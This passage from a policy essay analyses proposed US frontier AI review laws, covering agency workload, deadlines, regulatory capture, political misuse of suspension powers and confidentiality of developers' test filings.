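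The number of reviews should be manageable if the law covers only the most capable models. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year that needed review, the agency would have 30 reviews a year. A team that took 30 days over each could do 12 a year, so three teams would be enough if the releases were evenly spaced. But releases would cluster, because companies often respond to each other's launches. If four developers filed in the same week, one would have to wait.

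Khan therefore suggests that Congress consider having government staff do the assessments, instead of building an industry of certified private firms. Gottheimer makes a similar argument for the NSA, saying that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Anthropic would start with private evaluators but hopes a government agency could eventually take over.

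Under both OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act, a developer whose review runs late can release its model anyway. This rule stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also weakens review most when the agency is busiest. A developer might even gain by sending thousands of irrelevant files or launching at the same time as its rivals. Khan proposes a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Another option is to follow US environmental law, which lets a company ask a court to set a new deadline when an agency's review is late but doesn't grant the permit automatically.

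A complete log would allow a more selective rule. If every confirmatory run was well below the threshold and the log had passed the completeness check, the developer could release the model when the deadline passed. If any confirmatory run had crossed the threshold, the developer would have to wait until the agency finished its review. Since a developer could qualify for the faster route by hiding failed runs, the agency should reserve some staff for surprise checks on developers that use it.

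Even a review that finishes on time would delay a model's release. At the $1 million a day in the earlier invented example, 30 days would cost a developer $30 million on every model, including the safe ones. The American AI Security Act's maximum of 60 days is longer than OpenAI took to release GPT-6.2 Astra after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers could recover some of this time by filing as soon as they had chosen a snapshot and preparing the launch during the review. Delay would also hurt each company less if its rivals had to wait too. Minor updates could skip the review, provided the agency defines "minor" and spot-checks developers' use of the exemption.

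Khan also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal agency has working tests, developers could spend years subject to neither. Trahan's rewrite would reduce this risk by leaving stronger state laws in force.

### Capture and political pressure

The agency could come to depend on the companies it reviews. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its test methods with developers, and CAISI would need to hire people who had worked for them. Khan accepts that some of this is unavoidable, because the companies have so much of the expertise. She wants the agency to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. Staff would also need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before moving between the agency and a developer.

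Having a lead agency makes regulatory capture more damaging, because a developer has to win over only one body. Other agencies should therefore be able to read the full file and record their disagreement in it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive the verifiers' reports and could bring their own cases over violations, so they could act even if the federal government didn't.

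Politicians might also use the review to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to suspend models to the commerce secretary, a political appointee who must consult the under secretary but can act without their agreement. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

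The bill limits this power in several ways. The secretary has to notify Congress within three days of an order and publish final orders with reasons. No other federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the same procedure. But a court can't review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore delay a company's launch for up to 45 days on weak evidence without a judge ever reviewing that evidence. Anthropic's draft bill avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first, though that could delay the response in a real emergency.

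Another safeguard in Anthropic's framework would let the agency act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for the agency to invent a danger as a pretext. But if the agency's re-run put a model above the threshold, while the developer and its chosen evaluator both said it was below, the agency might have no grounds to act. A better limit would let the agency rely on its own tests only if it had set the tasks and the pass mark before it saw the model, and applied them to every developer. The agency would then have to declare its confirmatory runs in advance, just as developers would.

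Neither approach helps if officials ignore a dangerous result. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to. Publishing the agency's finding by a fixed date, even in two sentences, would at least let the public see when officials had not acted.

### Keeping the filings secret

A central file of every developer's test results would attract spies, thieves and competitors. It could reveal which models are best at hacking, how many model snapshots a company tested and when it plans to launch. Sharing the file with other agencies and 50 state attorneys general would increase the risk of a leak or theft.

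The lead agency can limit what a leak could expose by holding only the log entries and hashes for most runs and leaving the transcripts at the company. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident and catastrophic risk reports to officials who need to know, and it exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests. That exemption doesn't cover the unredacted transparency reports that developers file under a different section, which would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. Congress should extend the Act's exemption to these reports if it wants developers to include full test records in them.

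Even if the full results are kept secret, the public should learn something about them. The agency could publish the number of confirmatory runs, how many crossed the threshold, how many the developer excluded, and whether the agency's own test gave the same result. This information would not help an attacker much.

The agency also has to keep its own tasks secret from developers. Testing a model on the developer's servers exposes the tasks used, so the agency should either test models on computers it controls or write new tasks for the next review.
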